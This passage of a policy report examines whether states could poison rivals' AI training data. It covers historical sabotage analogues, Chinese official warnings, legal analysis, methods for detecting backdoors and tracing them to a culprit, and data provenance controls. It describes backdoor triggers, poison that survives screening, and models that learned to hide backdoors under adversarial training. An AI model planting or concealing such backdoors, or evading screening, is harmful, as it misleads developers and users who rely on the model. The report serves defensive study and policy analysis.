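The supply of doctored technology is well attested, but the most famous part of the story, the explosion it supposedly caused, is doubtful. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, wrote in a 2004 memoir that doctored control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells the story but acknowledges that its researchers had found no government documents to support it. Weiss mentions turbines but no explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who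 ran the KGB's office in the region, said in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that the only explosion there that year resulted from bad construction. The accounts also disagree on the date. The Archive puts the explosion around Halloween, the newspaper says Reed's book put it in summer, and Pchelintsev remembered it in April.

Stuxnet was a computer worm built to destroy Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges, and security specialists generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. It shows that states will invest heavily in sabotage that looks like malfunction. But it spread to computers outside its target, and security companies exposed it in 2010.

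A program called fast16 is a closer parallel to a poisoned model, because it made computers give wrong answers. The security company SentinelOne described it in April 2026 and dated it to about 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed in May that the program tampered with LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two commercial packages that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. It understated the pressure in simulations of high explosives, but only once the density of the material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when an implosion compresses it. In one version, the reported pressure fell from 100 per cent of the true value at a density of 30 towards 1 per cent at 60. If the decline was linear, a simulation that reached 33 would have shown a pressure about 10 per cent too low.

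Like a backdoor, fast16 tampered with results only under narrow conditions. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network. SentinelOne's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Pre-Stuxnet fast16* (2026), concluded that the attackers wanted the same wrong results across a whole facility, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on another machine would have found no discrepancy. The designers took care to keep fast16 inside the target's network.

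Two security companies have analysed the code, so its purpose is well established. Its origin and victim are less certain. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that fast16's name appears in a leak of US National Security Agency hacking tools, and that there is evidence Iran used LS-DYNA in nuclear weapons work. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, says it was used against Iran and is probably American, but Symantec names no state.

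Nobody knows how well fast16 worked. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistent results. The code contains alterations for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added a set for an older version after a set for a newer one. This may be because the users became suspicious and went back to the older version, so the attackers targeted that too.

These operations show that states have the patience for subtle sabotage, but they are weak evidence about whether poisoning training data would work. Fast16's developers could obtain the same simulation software as their target and test their changes until the errors looked right, whereas an outsider cannot test poisoned data on a rival's training run beforehand. The developers also wrote exact instructions, while poisoned data affects a model unpredictably, as the uneven results of Hu and colleagues'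 agent backdoors showed.

The Americans had another advantage in the Farewell operation because they knew what the KGB wanted and could supply a doctored version. The closest modern equivalent is a developer giving altered answers to a suspected copier. A developer could also leave doctored practice tasks where a data thief would find them, though no public case is known. Someone who posts false pages on the open web, by contrast, does not know who will collect them.

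### What would hold a state back

Poison in public data would also reach the saboteur's own country. Chinese and American developers train on many of the same web pages and on each other's open models. A page written to corrupt an American model could therefore end up in Alibaba's or DeepSeek's training data, and an American operation against Chinese models could affect Google, OpenAI and developers in allied countries. The government could warn its own companies which pages to remove, but any engineer who received the list could leak it. Making the bad behaviour appear only in response to a trigger would not stop the country's own models from learning it, and anyone who discovered the trigger could use it.

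A state would find it hard to know whether its poisoning had worked, though how hard depends on the target. China's leading developers release many of their models for download, so an American agency could test its trigger privately on its own computers. A Chinese agency would have to test most leading American models through their developers' services, where the developer might record the attempt. Neither agency could test a rival's secret military system in these ways. Even if a model misbehaved, the saboteur might not be able to tell whether the poisoning or an ordinary fault was the cause.

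Conti acknowledges that discovery would invite retaliation in kind, and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because it relies on outside data. Corrupted terrain images could make American surveillance systems misread a battlefield, and corrupted logistics data could delay critical supplies. If a poisoned system killed civilians, the rival government might also blame the saboteur, with some justification. As a remedy, Conti proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, but no published experiment has demonstrated that degree of control.

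Weiss argued that the operation would succeed even if the Soviets discovered the doctored goods, because they would then distrust everything else they had stolen. Conti similarly argues that a rival who loses confidence in its AI systems will hesitate and make mistakes. This argument is strong when the poison is confined to stolen goods, because only the thief suffers from the distrust, but much weaker for public data, which the saboteur's own companies also depend on. Conti accepts that poisoning could erode trust in AI worldwide but thinks national security justifies that risk, though a country that earns a lot from selling AI abroad might disagree.

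Stealing a rival's data may be worth more than corrupting it. A spy inside a rival's laboratory could copy its data, methods and plans for years, and each attempt to alter something would put that access at risk. A government also has reason to hold back if its companies copy the rival's models. If American agencies are right that Chinese developers rely on distilling Claude and ChatGPT, making those models worse would also harm the Chinese companies that learn from them. The leading country has more to gain from this kind of sabotage than a follower does.

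War would change these calculations. Confusing a rival for a few days might then matter more than years of stolen research, and a government already exchanging missiles with that rival would worry less about retaliation against its own data. But it would have to poison the rival's data in peacetime, when the reasons for restraint still applied.

### How Chinese authorities describe the threat

On 5 August 2025 China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned that polluted training data threatened AI and national security. Zou reports that the ministry was mostly concerned with false, invented and biased material of mixed origin, including errors that spread when models learn from other models' output. The ministry said such data could lead to harms such as market manipulation, public panic and wrong medical diagnoses, and called for stricter supervision of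 data sources and regular data cleaning.

The ministry cited research in which harmful output rose by 11.2 per cent when 0.01 per cent of the training text was false. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese newspaper, added that it rose by 7.2 per cent when 0.001 per cent was false. These figures are hard to interpret without the original rate of harmful output. If a model gave 10 harmful answers in every 1,000, a relative increase of 11.2 per cent would bring the number to about 11.

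Chinese specialists disagree about how much of the pollution is deliberate. Dong Jiwei, who heads a company's AI research institute, told Science and Technology Daily that it could come from poisoning or from careless collection. Zhang warned of malicious campaigns to insert content contrary to "core socialist values", citing foreign models that had produced separatist material about Tibet. That is weak evidence of poisoning, because a model trained mostly on foreign writing would often contradict Beijing on Tibet even if nobody had tampered with its data. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, said that malicious acts were usually isolated rather than coordinated.

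The ministry was more direct in a notice of 21 April 2026, in which it accused hostile foreign forces and extremists of using AI poisoning to spread false information and rumours, according to the Chinese trade publication Data Yuan. Data Yuan's account includes no example of such a foreign campaign. The notice followed a television exposé about advertising. Reporters invented a smart bracelet with "quantum entanglement sensing" and used a commercial service to publish dozens of fake reviews. Within hours or days, several Chinese chatbots were recommending the bracelet.

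As with the Azov story, that is too fast for training, so the chatbots almost certainly found the reviews by searching the web. Chinese officials and journalists use the same word, 投毒 (poisoning), for this kind of marketing and for corrupted training data, so their warnings cover much more than state sabotage of training.

In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six major risks from AI. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that the first was hostile forces using generative AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. This does not require corrupting anyone's training data. Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse the United States of using either against China.

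## Is it lawful to steal or corrupt another state's training data?

Stealing another state's training data usually breaks that state's criminal law, but no general rule of international law forbids espionage. The law on corrupting the data is less settled. Governments disagree about whether secretly altering files violates a state's sovereignty and whether data counts as an object that the law of war protects.

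Two hypothetical operations show where these disagreements matter. In one, a state publishes false pages on the open web and hopes that a rival's developers will train on them. In the other, its agents alter labelled images held by a military contractor that trains recognition software for the rival's drones.

### Why international law tolerates spying

The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, brought together the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, the best-known guide to international law on cyber operations. According to the CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, they concluded that peacetime spying does not in itself violate international law, although the method might. For example, spies who cut off a hospital's power to reach a server would still be responsible for the power cut.

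The main argument for this view is that nearly every state spies. Customary law rests on what states do and accept as lawful, and the United States argued in 2016 that such a widespread practice indicates that customary law contains no general ban on spying. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* reproduces the statement.

Governments have tried to make an exception for commercial theft. In 2015 the G20 countries, and separately the United States and China, pledged not to steal trade secrets by hacking in order to give companies an advantage. These pledges would cover Chinese agents who hacked Mercor and passed its practice tasks to a Chinese developer, but not agents who copied drone footage for their own army's use. The pledges are political commitments, and most specialists do not think they created a binding rule.

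The argument from common practice is weaker for altering data than for copying it. States openly defend their right to collect intelligence but seldom defend sabotage, and altering a dataset can cause accidents that copying it would not.

### Force and intervention

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to develop AI, without advocating that it do so. They concluded that poisoning would probably not be a use of force, and that the same is true of most cyber operations, even disruptive ones. They note that many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, but that no state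 has publicly called it one.

Their conclusion is more convincing for poison that slows research than for a backdoor that makes a drone fire on its own side. Lawyers generally judge a cyber operation by its consequences. Under the US Defense Department's manual, which Emily Bobenrieth discusses in *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025), the test for a cyber attack is whether its effects would count as force if physical means had caused them. Deaths from a poisoned drone might well meet that test, even years after the poisoning.

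An operation short of force may still be an unlawful intervention, but only if it is coercive and concerns something a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system. Corn and Jensen argue that coercion depends on the saboteur's aim. Poisoning might qualify if it were meant to dictate China's policy or deprive the country of something it has a right to control, but might not if it only made Chinese research less productive. They acknowledge that states have provided few precedents, if any.

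In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) doubts that covert poisoning is coercive, because the victim's government remains free to choose its policies. But Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that manipulating another state's electoral system to change a result would be unlawful intervention. Such manipulation could happen without the victim's knowledge. By the same reasoning, secretly controlling what a rival's drones can recognise might deprive the rival of control over its defence. False web pages that slant a chatbot's answers are closer to propaganda, which is rarely coercive.

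### Sovereignty

Governments disagree most about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and the computers in it. The table applies the three main positions Kurosaki describes to the two operations and to simply copying the contractor's files.

| Position | Main supporters | Copying the files | Altering the files | Publishing false pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach | African Union, France, Austria | Unlawful | Unlawful | Probably lawful, since it needs no unauthorised access |
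| A breach depends on the effects | Most Western states | Usually lawful | Disputed, at least until harm appears | Lawful unless serious harm follows |
| Sovereignty is not a separate rule | United Kingdom | Lawful | Lawful unless it amounts to intervention | Lawful unless it amounts to intervention |

The African Union (2024) took the strictest position on behalf of its 55 members, and Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) welcomed it. France's statements are broader in one respect, because they also cover any effects a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means. Read literally, that could include false web pages. China declared in 2021 that unauthorised penetration of another state's networks can be wrongful, but its wording may also require disruption, damage or some other injury to the state's rights.

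The Tallinn experts look for physical damage, loss of function or interference with the work of government. A backdoored model arguably loses some function as soon as it learns the backdoor, but as Kurosaki points out, nobody can prove this until the model malfunctions, perhaps years later. Some governments go further. Sweden holds that altering data may violate sovereignty even without physical harm. Canada holds that other states must not seriously harm government functions, including national defence and the services it depends on, but it considers espionage lawful. On Canada's view, copying the contractor's images would be lawful, but altering them could be a breach if it did enough damage.

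The United States has left the question open, saying that remote cyber operations on foreign territory are not automatically unlawful but may be in some circumstances. This protects its own agencies' freedom to operate, as Britain's position does for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Kurosaki argues that these positions also limit how both countries can respond when someone breaks into their AI developers. A state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, only in response to a breach of international law. Without a breach, it can use only measures such as sanctions and expelling diplomats.

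Kurosaki expects AI to push more states towards the strictest position. That is far from certain, since the United States and Britain have strong reasons to resist it. The strictest position would also do little about the poisoning of public web pages, which Hershkovitz stresses in an INSS memorandum requires no break-in.

### When the states are at war

The law of armed conflict restricts what armies may target, but only once a conflict exists. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White points out that states will mostly poison data before a conflict, and that later harm does not bring the earlier act under that law. White suggests drawing on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that preserves basic humanitarian principles where no specific rule applies, but concedes that the conventional view confines the clause to wartime and that extending it would not produce detailed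 rules.

During a war, the lawfulness of stealing or corrupting training data depends largely on how "attack" and "object" are defined. The fullest set of restrictions applies only to an "attack", meaning an act of violence, and the ban on attacking civilian property protects only "objects". Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, counted governments' published positions on both terms. Of the 24 that mentioned attacks, six require physical harm or something comparable, 12 take a broader view that can include disabling a system, and six have not settled the question. Only 11 have addressed data, of which seven consider it an object, two do not, and two want further study.

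Most of the Tallinn experts held that data is not an object because the word traditionally means something visible and tangible, and Schmitt (2015) defended this view against critics. The International Committee of the Red Cross, however, argues that the law would fail in its purpose if armies could freely delete or tamper with civilians' medical, tax or bank records.

Whether data is an object matters less for the contractor's images than one might expect. If it is, the images are probably a lawful military target, because they contribute to military action and spoiling them would bring a definite advantage. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* reaches the same conclusion about records of a state's warships and aircraft. If data is not an object, altering the images is an attack only if physical harm is foreseeable.

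Whether data counts as an object matters much more if the same dataset also trains civilian systems. The principle of distinction forbids targeting civilian objects, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who regards data as an object must count damage to the civilian data as part of that harm, while one who does not can leave it out but must still take care to spare civilians.

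In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) proposes treating tampering with an AI system as an attack when the person responsible can foresee violent results. General poisoning is less likely to qualify, because the poisoner seldom knows when or where the rival will use the system. A backdoor is most likely to qualify, because the poisoner controls when it takes effect. A state that used a backdoor to make a rival's drones open fire would have to check the targets and weigh the danger to civilians, as if the drones were its own.

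The Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide by another group of experts, does not transfer those duties to a saboteur who merely foresees that a weapon will fire indiscriminately. Kwik would transfer them because the weapon's owner often cannot detect the tampering. Poisoning that only stopped drones from recognising tanks would be more like camouflage, which is lawful. Corrupted advice to a commander is harder to classify because, as Kwik notes in Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a person decides whether to follow it.

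False web pages that only slant a chatbot's answers would probably count as wartime propaganda, which states have long tolerated. But a backdoor planted in public pages could end up in hospital software as easily as in a weapon. If the backdoor was likely to cause physical harm, publishing it would probably be an indiscriminate attack, because the state could not confine the effects to military targets.

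### American law

An American operation would also need authority under US law. Conti's article for the Lieber Institute relies on Title 50 of the US Code, under which the president must approve a covert action in a formal finding and Congress must receive notice. A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of a federal statute, but the provision sets no such limit for international law. It also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. Government lawyers would therefore have to consider whether pages planted to corrupt Chinese models might also slant the answers of American ones, although an unintended effect would probably not break the rule.

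The armed forces may not need a presidential finding, because in 2018 Congress classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which fall outside the definition of covert action.

The main criminal statute for foreign agents is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. It covers copying, altering or destroying a trade secret without permission, so it could apply to poisoning as well as theft. To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The contractor's images would probably qualify, but a collection of public web pages that anyone can download would not.

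The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding one's authorised access. It is hard to apply to insiders because they have permission to open the files. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded authorised access, because the sergeant was entitled to use the database. An engineer who copies files they are allowed to open at work is therefore probably safe from this part of the law. Prosecutors can still use trade-secret law, as they did with Linwei Ding.

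An insider who alters the files is in a weaker legal position. The same act also prohibits intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had deleted his employer's files, even though his job gave him access to them. Under that reasoning, an engineer who is allowed to edit training data would still break the law by sabotaging it.

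Copying a model's answers through a paid interface, as Chinese developers allegedly did, is another hard case. The customer has access, and after *Van Buren* a breach of the terms of service is a weak basis for a hacking charge. The charge is stronger if the customer was banned and returned under a false name. Trade-secret law is also hard to apply, since the company sends the answers to anyone who pays, and the law permits reverse engineering. But it prohibits obtaining secrets by misrepresentation, which might cover false accounts. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI developer could make a similar argument about millions of its model's answers.

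### Chinese law

China's criminal law covers much of the same conduct. Article 286 punishes people who unlawfully delete, alter or add to data in a computer system, if the consequences are serious. Poisoning fits "add to" well. Since 2021, another article has punished stealing or buying trade secrets for any foreign organisation or person. The American economic-espionage offence is narrower because it requires a link to a foreign government. China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also protects data "related to national security and interests", which is broad enough that it could cover road recordings or industrial datasets that their owners never classified as secret.

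The rules for China's own agencies are much less specific. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 lets them use "necessary" methods at home and abroad, and requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist them. It does not require written approval of an operation from the country's leader or notice to the legislature.

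## Can poisoning be detected and traced to a state?

Developers can detect some poisoning, especially backdoors in which a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. In tests, a Microsoft scanner found 88 per cent of such backdoors with no false alarms. Detection is much less reliable when the developer does not know what kind of poisoning to look for. Finding a backdoor does not reveal who planted it, so tracing it to a state requires evidence from outside the model, such as payment records or an insider's testimony.

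### Screening the data

Developers' existing filters mostly check whether text or code looks well made, so they detect poisoning poorly. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, for example, the StarCoder2 pipeline kept deliberately faulty code almost as often as ordinary code.

A developer can filter poison more effectively when it knows what kind to look for. For example, a language model can be used to flag text to which it assigns a very low probability, which would catch most strings of gibberish. Hershkovitz warns that screening tools struggle with poison designed to look valid, and some experimental poisons have survived screening.

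Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean text. The result is:

Poisoned documents left: 250 × 0.01 = 2.5

Clean documents discarded: 999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1 million

The developer loses a thousandth of its data, which it can tolerate, and two or three poisoned documents remain. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a simple backdoor.

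The same filter would be much less useful to an investigator who wanted to find and study the poison. It flags about 4,000 clean documents for every poisoned one, and one person reading them all at a minute each would need about eight years of full-time work. Spot checks would not help much either. A random sample of a million documents would have only a 22 per cent chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned ones, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that such checks get harder as datasets grow.

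The example's weak point is its assumption that the filter catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents, because a developer can measure that rate only on poison it already has. If the 250 documents were of an unfamiliar kind, the filter might catch half, leaving 125, or a tenth, leaving 225. Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250, so it is unclear whether 125 or 225 would be enough. An attacker could also publish more documents. If 25,000 reached the 99 per cent filter, 250 would get through, though a developer would be more likely to notice a campaign of that size.

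### Watching the training run

During training, developers track how well the model predicts text on average. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens barely change that average.

Developers also save copies of the model during training. Once they know a trigger, they can test each copy in turn to find when the backdoor appeared. In the 250-document experiment, it appeared fairly suddenly, partway through training. The timing would help investigators, but they would still have to search all the data used before that point, because it would contain most of the poison that caused the backdoor.

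Without a known trigger, developers must audit a copy saved during training as they would a finished model. An early audit can save money, because they can go back to a clean copy instead of starting again. Trying to train the bad behaviour away is riskier. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could teach a model to hide its backdoor better.

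### Auditing the finished model

Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors in models whose files an auditor can download. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) found that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of these outputs repeat fragments of training examples, often including the trigger.

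The scanner then picks out recurring phrases and adds each one to ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to have three effects: the model processes it almost separately from the question, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs sharply from the usual one. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. The method works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, although the final check has to suit the kind of behaviour, such as counting security flaws for insecure code.

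A defender who knows what bad behaviour to look for can search directly for the trigger that causes it. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test such methods. In one test, they inserted some 24,000 tokens into prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. They had included the real trigger among these tokens, so the test shows only whether a search would recognise the trigger after trying it. Finding an unknown trigger is harder because it may be several tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token phrases and 33 trillion three-token ones.

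Other methods monitor a model in use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can detect a backdoor about to take effect even if nobody knows the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a system that compares a model's answers with its normal ones and also tests it with questions whose answers are known. Both methods can catch a backdoor only when the trigger appears.

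| Method | What the defender needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response (87.8%); 5 of 6 with insecure code | None among 13 clean models |
| Token search (Hughes and colleagues) | The files and a behaviour to look for | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | In one model, 97% of random tokens also produced the behaviour |
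| Probes | Access to internal activity | Score above 99%, where guessing gives 50% | Included in the score |
| Comparison with normal answers | Examples of normal answers | 92.5% accuracy on a known backdoored model | None |

The scanner's result is impressive, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of clearing all 13. The rate matters a great deal for a public library of models. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with an 88 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 88 of them, along with about 1,000 clean models. Discarding a clean document does almost no harm, but wrongly accusing a company of publishing a backdoored model could do serious harm.

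The tested models were also small, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning. Models might memorise poison from pretraining less well. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and notes that it works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response. The scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider could not use it on Claude or ChatGPT.

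Some backdoors have no trigger phrase to find. One of Hughes and colleagues' models, for example, wrote negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes looking for such behaviour by comparing the suspect model with one the auditor trusts. The auditor trains the trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to set off the hidden behaviour, so the trusted model does not learn to imitate it. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of subjects and looks for prompts where their internal activity still differs.

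This worked very well on a model that quoted Voldemort when users expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. By one measure, the trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while similar harmless prompts scored 3.7. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that slanted a model's policy advice when users claimed to work for the federal government, which is closer to what a state might want. Its trigger prompts scored 7.0, and similar harmless ones scored 3.7.

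*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, partly because models have many harmless behaviours that work the same way, such as switching languages when they see the words "Respond Spanish:". Results from Microsoft and from Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that this is too pessimistic, since both methods found backdoors without that knowledge. But false alarms are a real risk. Haselhorst and colleagues' method also picks up political censorship and cheating on coding tasks, so a flag indicates unusual behaviour but not necessarily sabotage.

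### From a corrupted model to a culprit

An accusation that a state poisoned a model combines four findings, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence that would support it | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered or planted the data | An earlier copy that differs, or a record of who added the material | Routine edits or honest mistakes |
| The data caused the behaviour | A model trained without it behaves normally | Other data or later training produced the behaviour |
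| The person responsible meant to affect a model | Plans, trial runs, or a trigger with no ordinary use | Advertising, propaganda or a prank aimed at people |
| A state directed the work | Orders, payments, intercepted messages or testimony | A company, criminal or volunteer acted alone |

Good provenance records would make it much easier to show that somebody altered the data. To show that the data caused the behaviour, a developer would ideally retrain the model without that data, which for a frontier model means weeks or months of work. Training a smaller model with and without the data is cheaper, but the larger model may have learned something different. The outputs that Microsoft's scanner collects could also help, because any fragment of a poisoned example in them would give investigators text to search for in the training data and on the web.

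Examining a model's internal workings can show which part of the model produces a behaviour, but not which training documents caused it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch of language. To find the features that did, the researchers had to suppress features and check whether the switch stopped.

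Intent is easiest to infer from the poison itself. A meaningless phrase that makes an agent download a program from an unknown server is unlikely to be an accident. A slant in answers about Taiwan is much weaker evidence, because ordinary news and a developer's own choices can produce it.

Investigators may be unable to prove who sponsored an operation, as with the fast16 sabotage program and the Pravda network. Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution for poisoned models as immature and costly. Better tools could link a model to a document and perhaps that document to an account, but investigators would still have to find out who controlled the account.

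### An accident that looks like a backdoor

A finding about DeepSeek-R1 shows how easily one could mistake an accident of training for sabotage. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks. It combined each task with 121 versions of a background instruction, some of which stated that the code was for a financial institution or a group run by Uyghurs. It ran each combination five times and had another model grade the code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time without any added wording, and 27.2 per cent of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

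CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, even though the behaviour looks like a backdoor that punishes Beijing's opponents. It said it could not determine the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to follow them may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. That association could then have affected its code, much as training on insecure code made GPT-4o misbehave in unrelated conversations. The Decoder suggests a simpler explanation, which is that there may be fewer good programming sources for regions such as Tibet.

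There is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1's political rules are part of the model itself. When CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy, it refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of cases. The model sometimes planned the whole answer in its reasoning before refusing. A filter in DeepSeek's app could not have caused these refusals, because the test did not use the app.

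Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced a similar pattern without designing a trigger. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were harmful when the question mentioned the maritime industry. A developer could get a similar result by accidentally mixing bad data with good, and an auditor might mistake the subject of the bad data for a planted trigger.

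The evidence for the DeepSeek effect is also mixed. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 more vulnerable programs than usual. CrowdStrike reported statistically significant differences for several versions, but did not say whether it had corrected for comparing 120 versions with the baseline. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of them would differ significantly by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the overall pattern, since the versions with worse results included those mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet.

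In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz compared two of the triggers with a control and saw no noticeable difference. The test used 20 tasks, run five times each, too few to detect an eight-point rise reliably. Its grader also judged about 85 per cent of the code vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for an increase. The researcher warned that the method might be why no effect appeared.

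*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether mentioning an industry affects code security in six models, including DeepSeek-R1. Automatic checkers flagged 14.0 per cent of programs written for neutral prompts and 11.4 per cent of those written for sectors such as energy and defence, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes it less likely that the industrial setting alone explains the Tibet result, but the study did not test political wording. The checkers flagged 1.8 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's programs overall. Estimates for one model range from about 2 to 85 per cent, so the choice of tasks and grader changes the measured rate by far more than the effect CrowdStrike reported.

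Even if the effect is real, sabotage has not been established, because nobody has identified altered data, shown what caused the behaviour or produced evidence that anyone wanted it. The Chinese state may still have contributed, since its rules on political content could have led to insecure code that no official intended.

### What the lack of public cases means

No public case establishes all four findings for a state that poisoned a rival's model. A simple rule of probability helps in judging what this silence is worth:

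new odds = old odds × P(silence if states have done it) ÷ P(silence if they have not)

If no state has poisoned a rival's training data, there is nothing to expose, so the probability of seeing no public cases is close to 1. If a state has done it, that probability cannot be more than 1. The lack of public cases can therefore lower the odds that states have poisoned rivals' data, or leave them about the same, but it cannot raise them. Anyone who argues that the lack of cases shows the attackers' skill is treating missing evidence as proof.

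The more likely an operation was to become public, the more the lack of exposed cases counts against its having happened. Suppose there was an even chance that one operation took place, and a one in five chance that such an operation would have been exposed by now. With no exposure, the probability that it took place falls from 50 to 44 per cent. If the even odds were instead between no operations and five independent ones, the probability of the five would fall to about 25 per cent. The lack of exposed cases is therefore better evidence against widespread poisoning than against a few operations.

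Past cases suggest that sabotage can take a long time to expose. It took about 20 years to expose fast16 and 15 to expose the Farewell operation. Poisoning may be even harder to expose, since the victim could mistake its effects for an ordinary fault. A developer that did find poison might keep quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence service might stay silent so it could watch the attacker.

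Detection also depends on the method. Researchers at DFRLab, NewsGuard and elsewhere look for propaganda on the open web, so they would have a fair chance of discovering a large, crude campaign there. Outsiders have almost no chance of finding an insider's changes to a private dataset, so the lack of public cases is very weak evidence that such changes haven't happened.

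## What provenance and security controls would AI developers need?

Developers would need signed records of their data, limits on who can change it, and separate measures to stop people copying it. Developers can use signed records to detect changes made to a file after they collected it, but not poisoning of a web page before a crawler copied it. Several governments now recommend most of these controls, but the detailed American standards for companies that train models are unfinished.

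### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash, also called a digital fingerprint, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same contents always give the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No publicly known method can practically produce a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

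Developers can list every file in a dataset, along with its hash, in a manifest. An intruder who changes a file could also replace its hash, so the developer signs the manifest, using a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check with a matching public key. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered manifest, but an employee who holds the key can.

A tamper-evident log records who changed what, and when. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

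H(n) = hash(entry n + H(n−1))

If somebody rewrites an entry in a hash-chained log, its hash changes and so does every later one. An administrator with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside that administrator's control, such as an auditor. A rewritten log would no longer match the hash the auditor holds.

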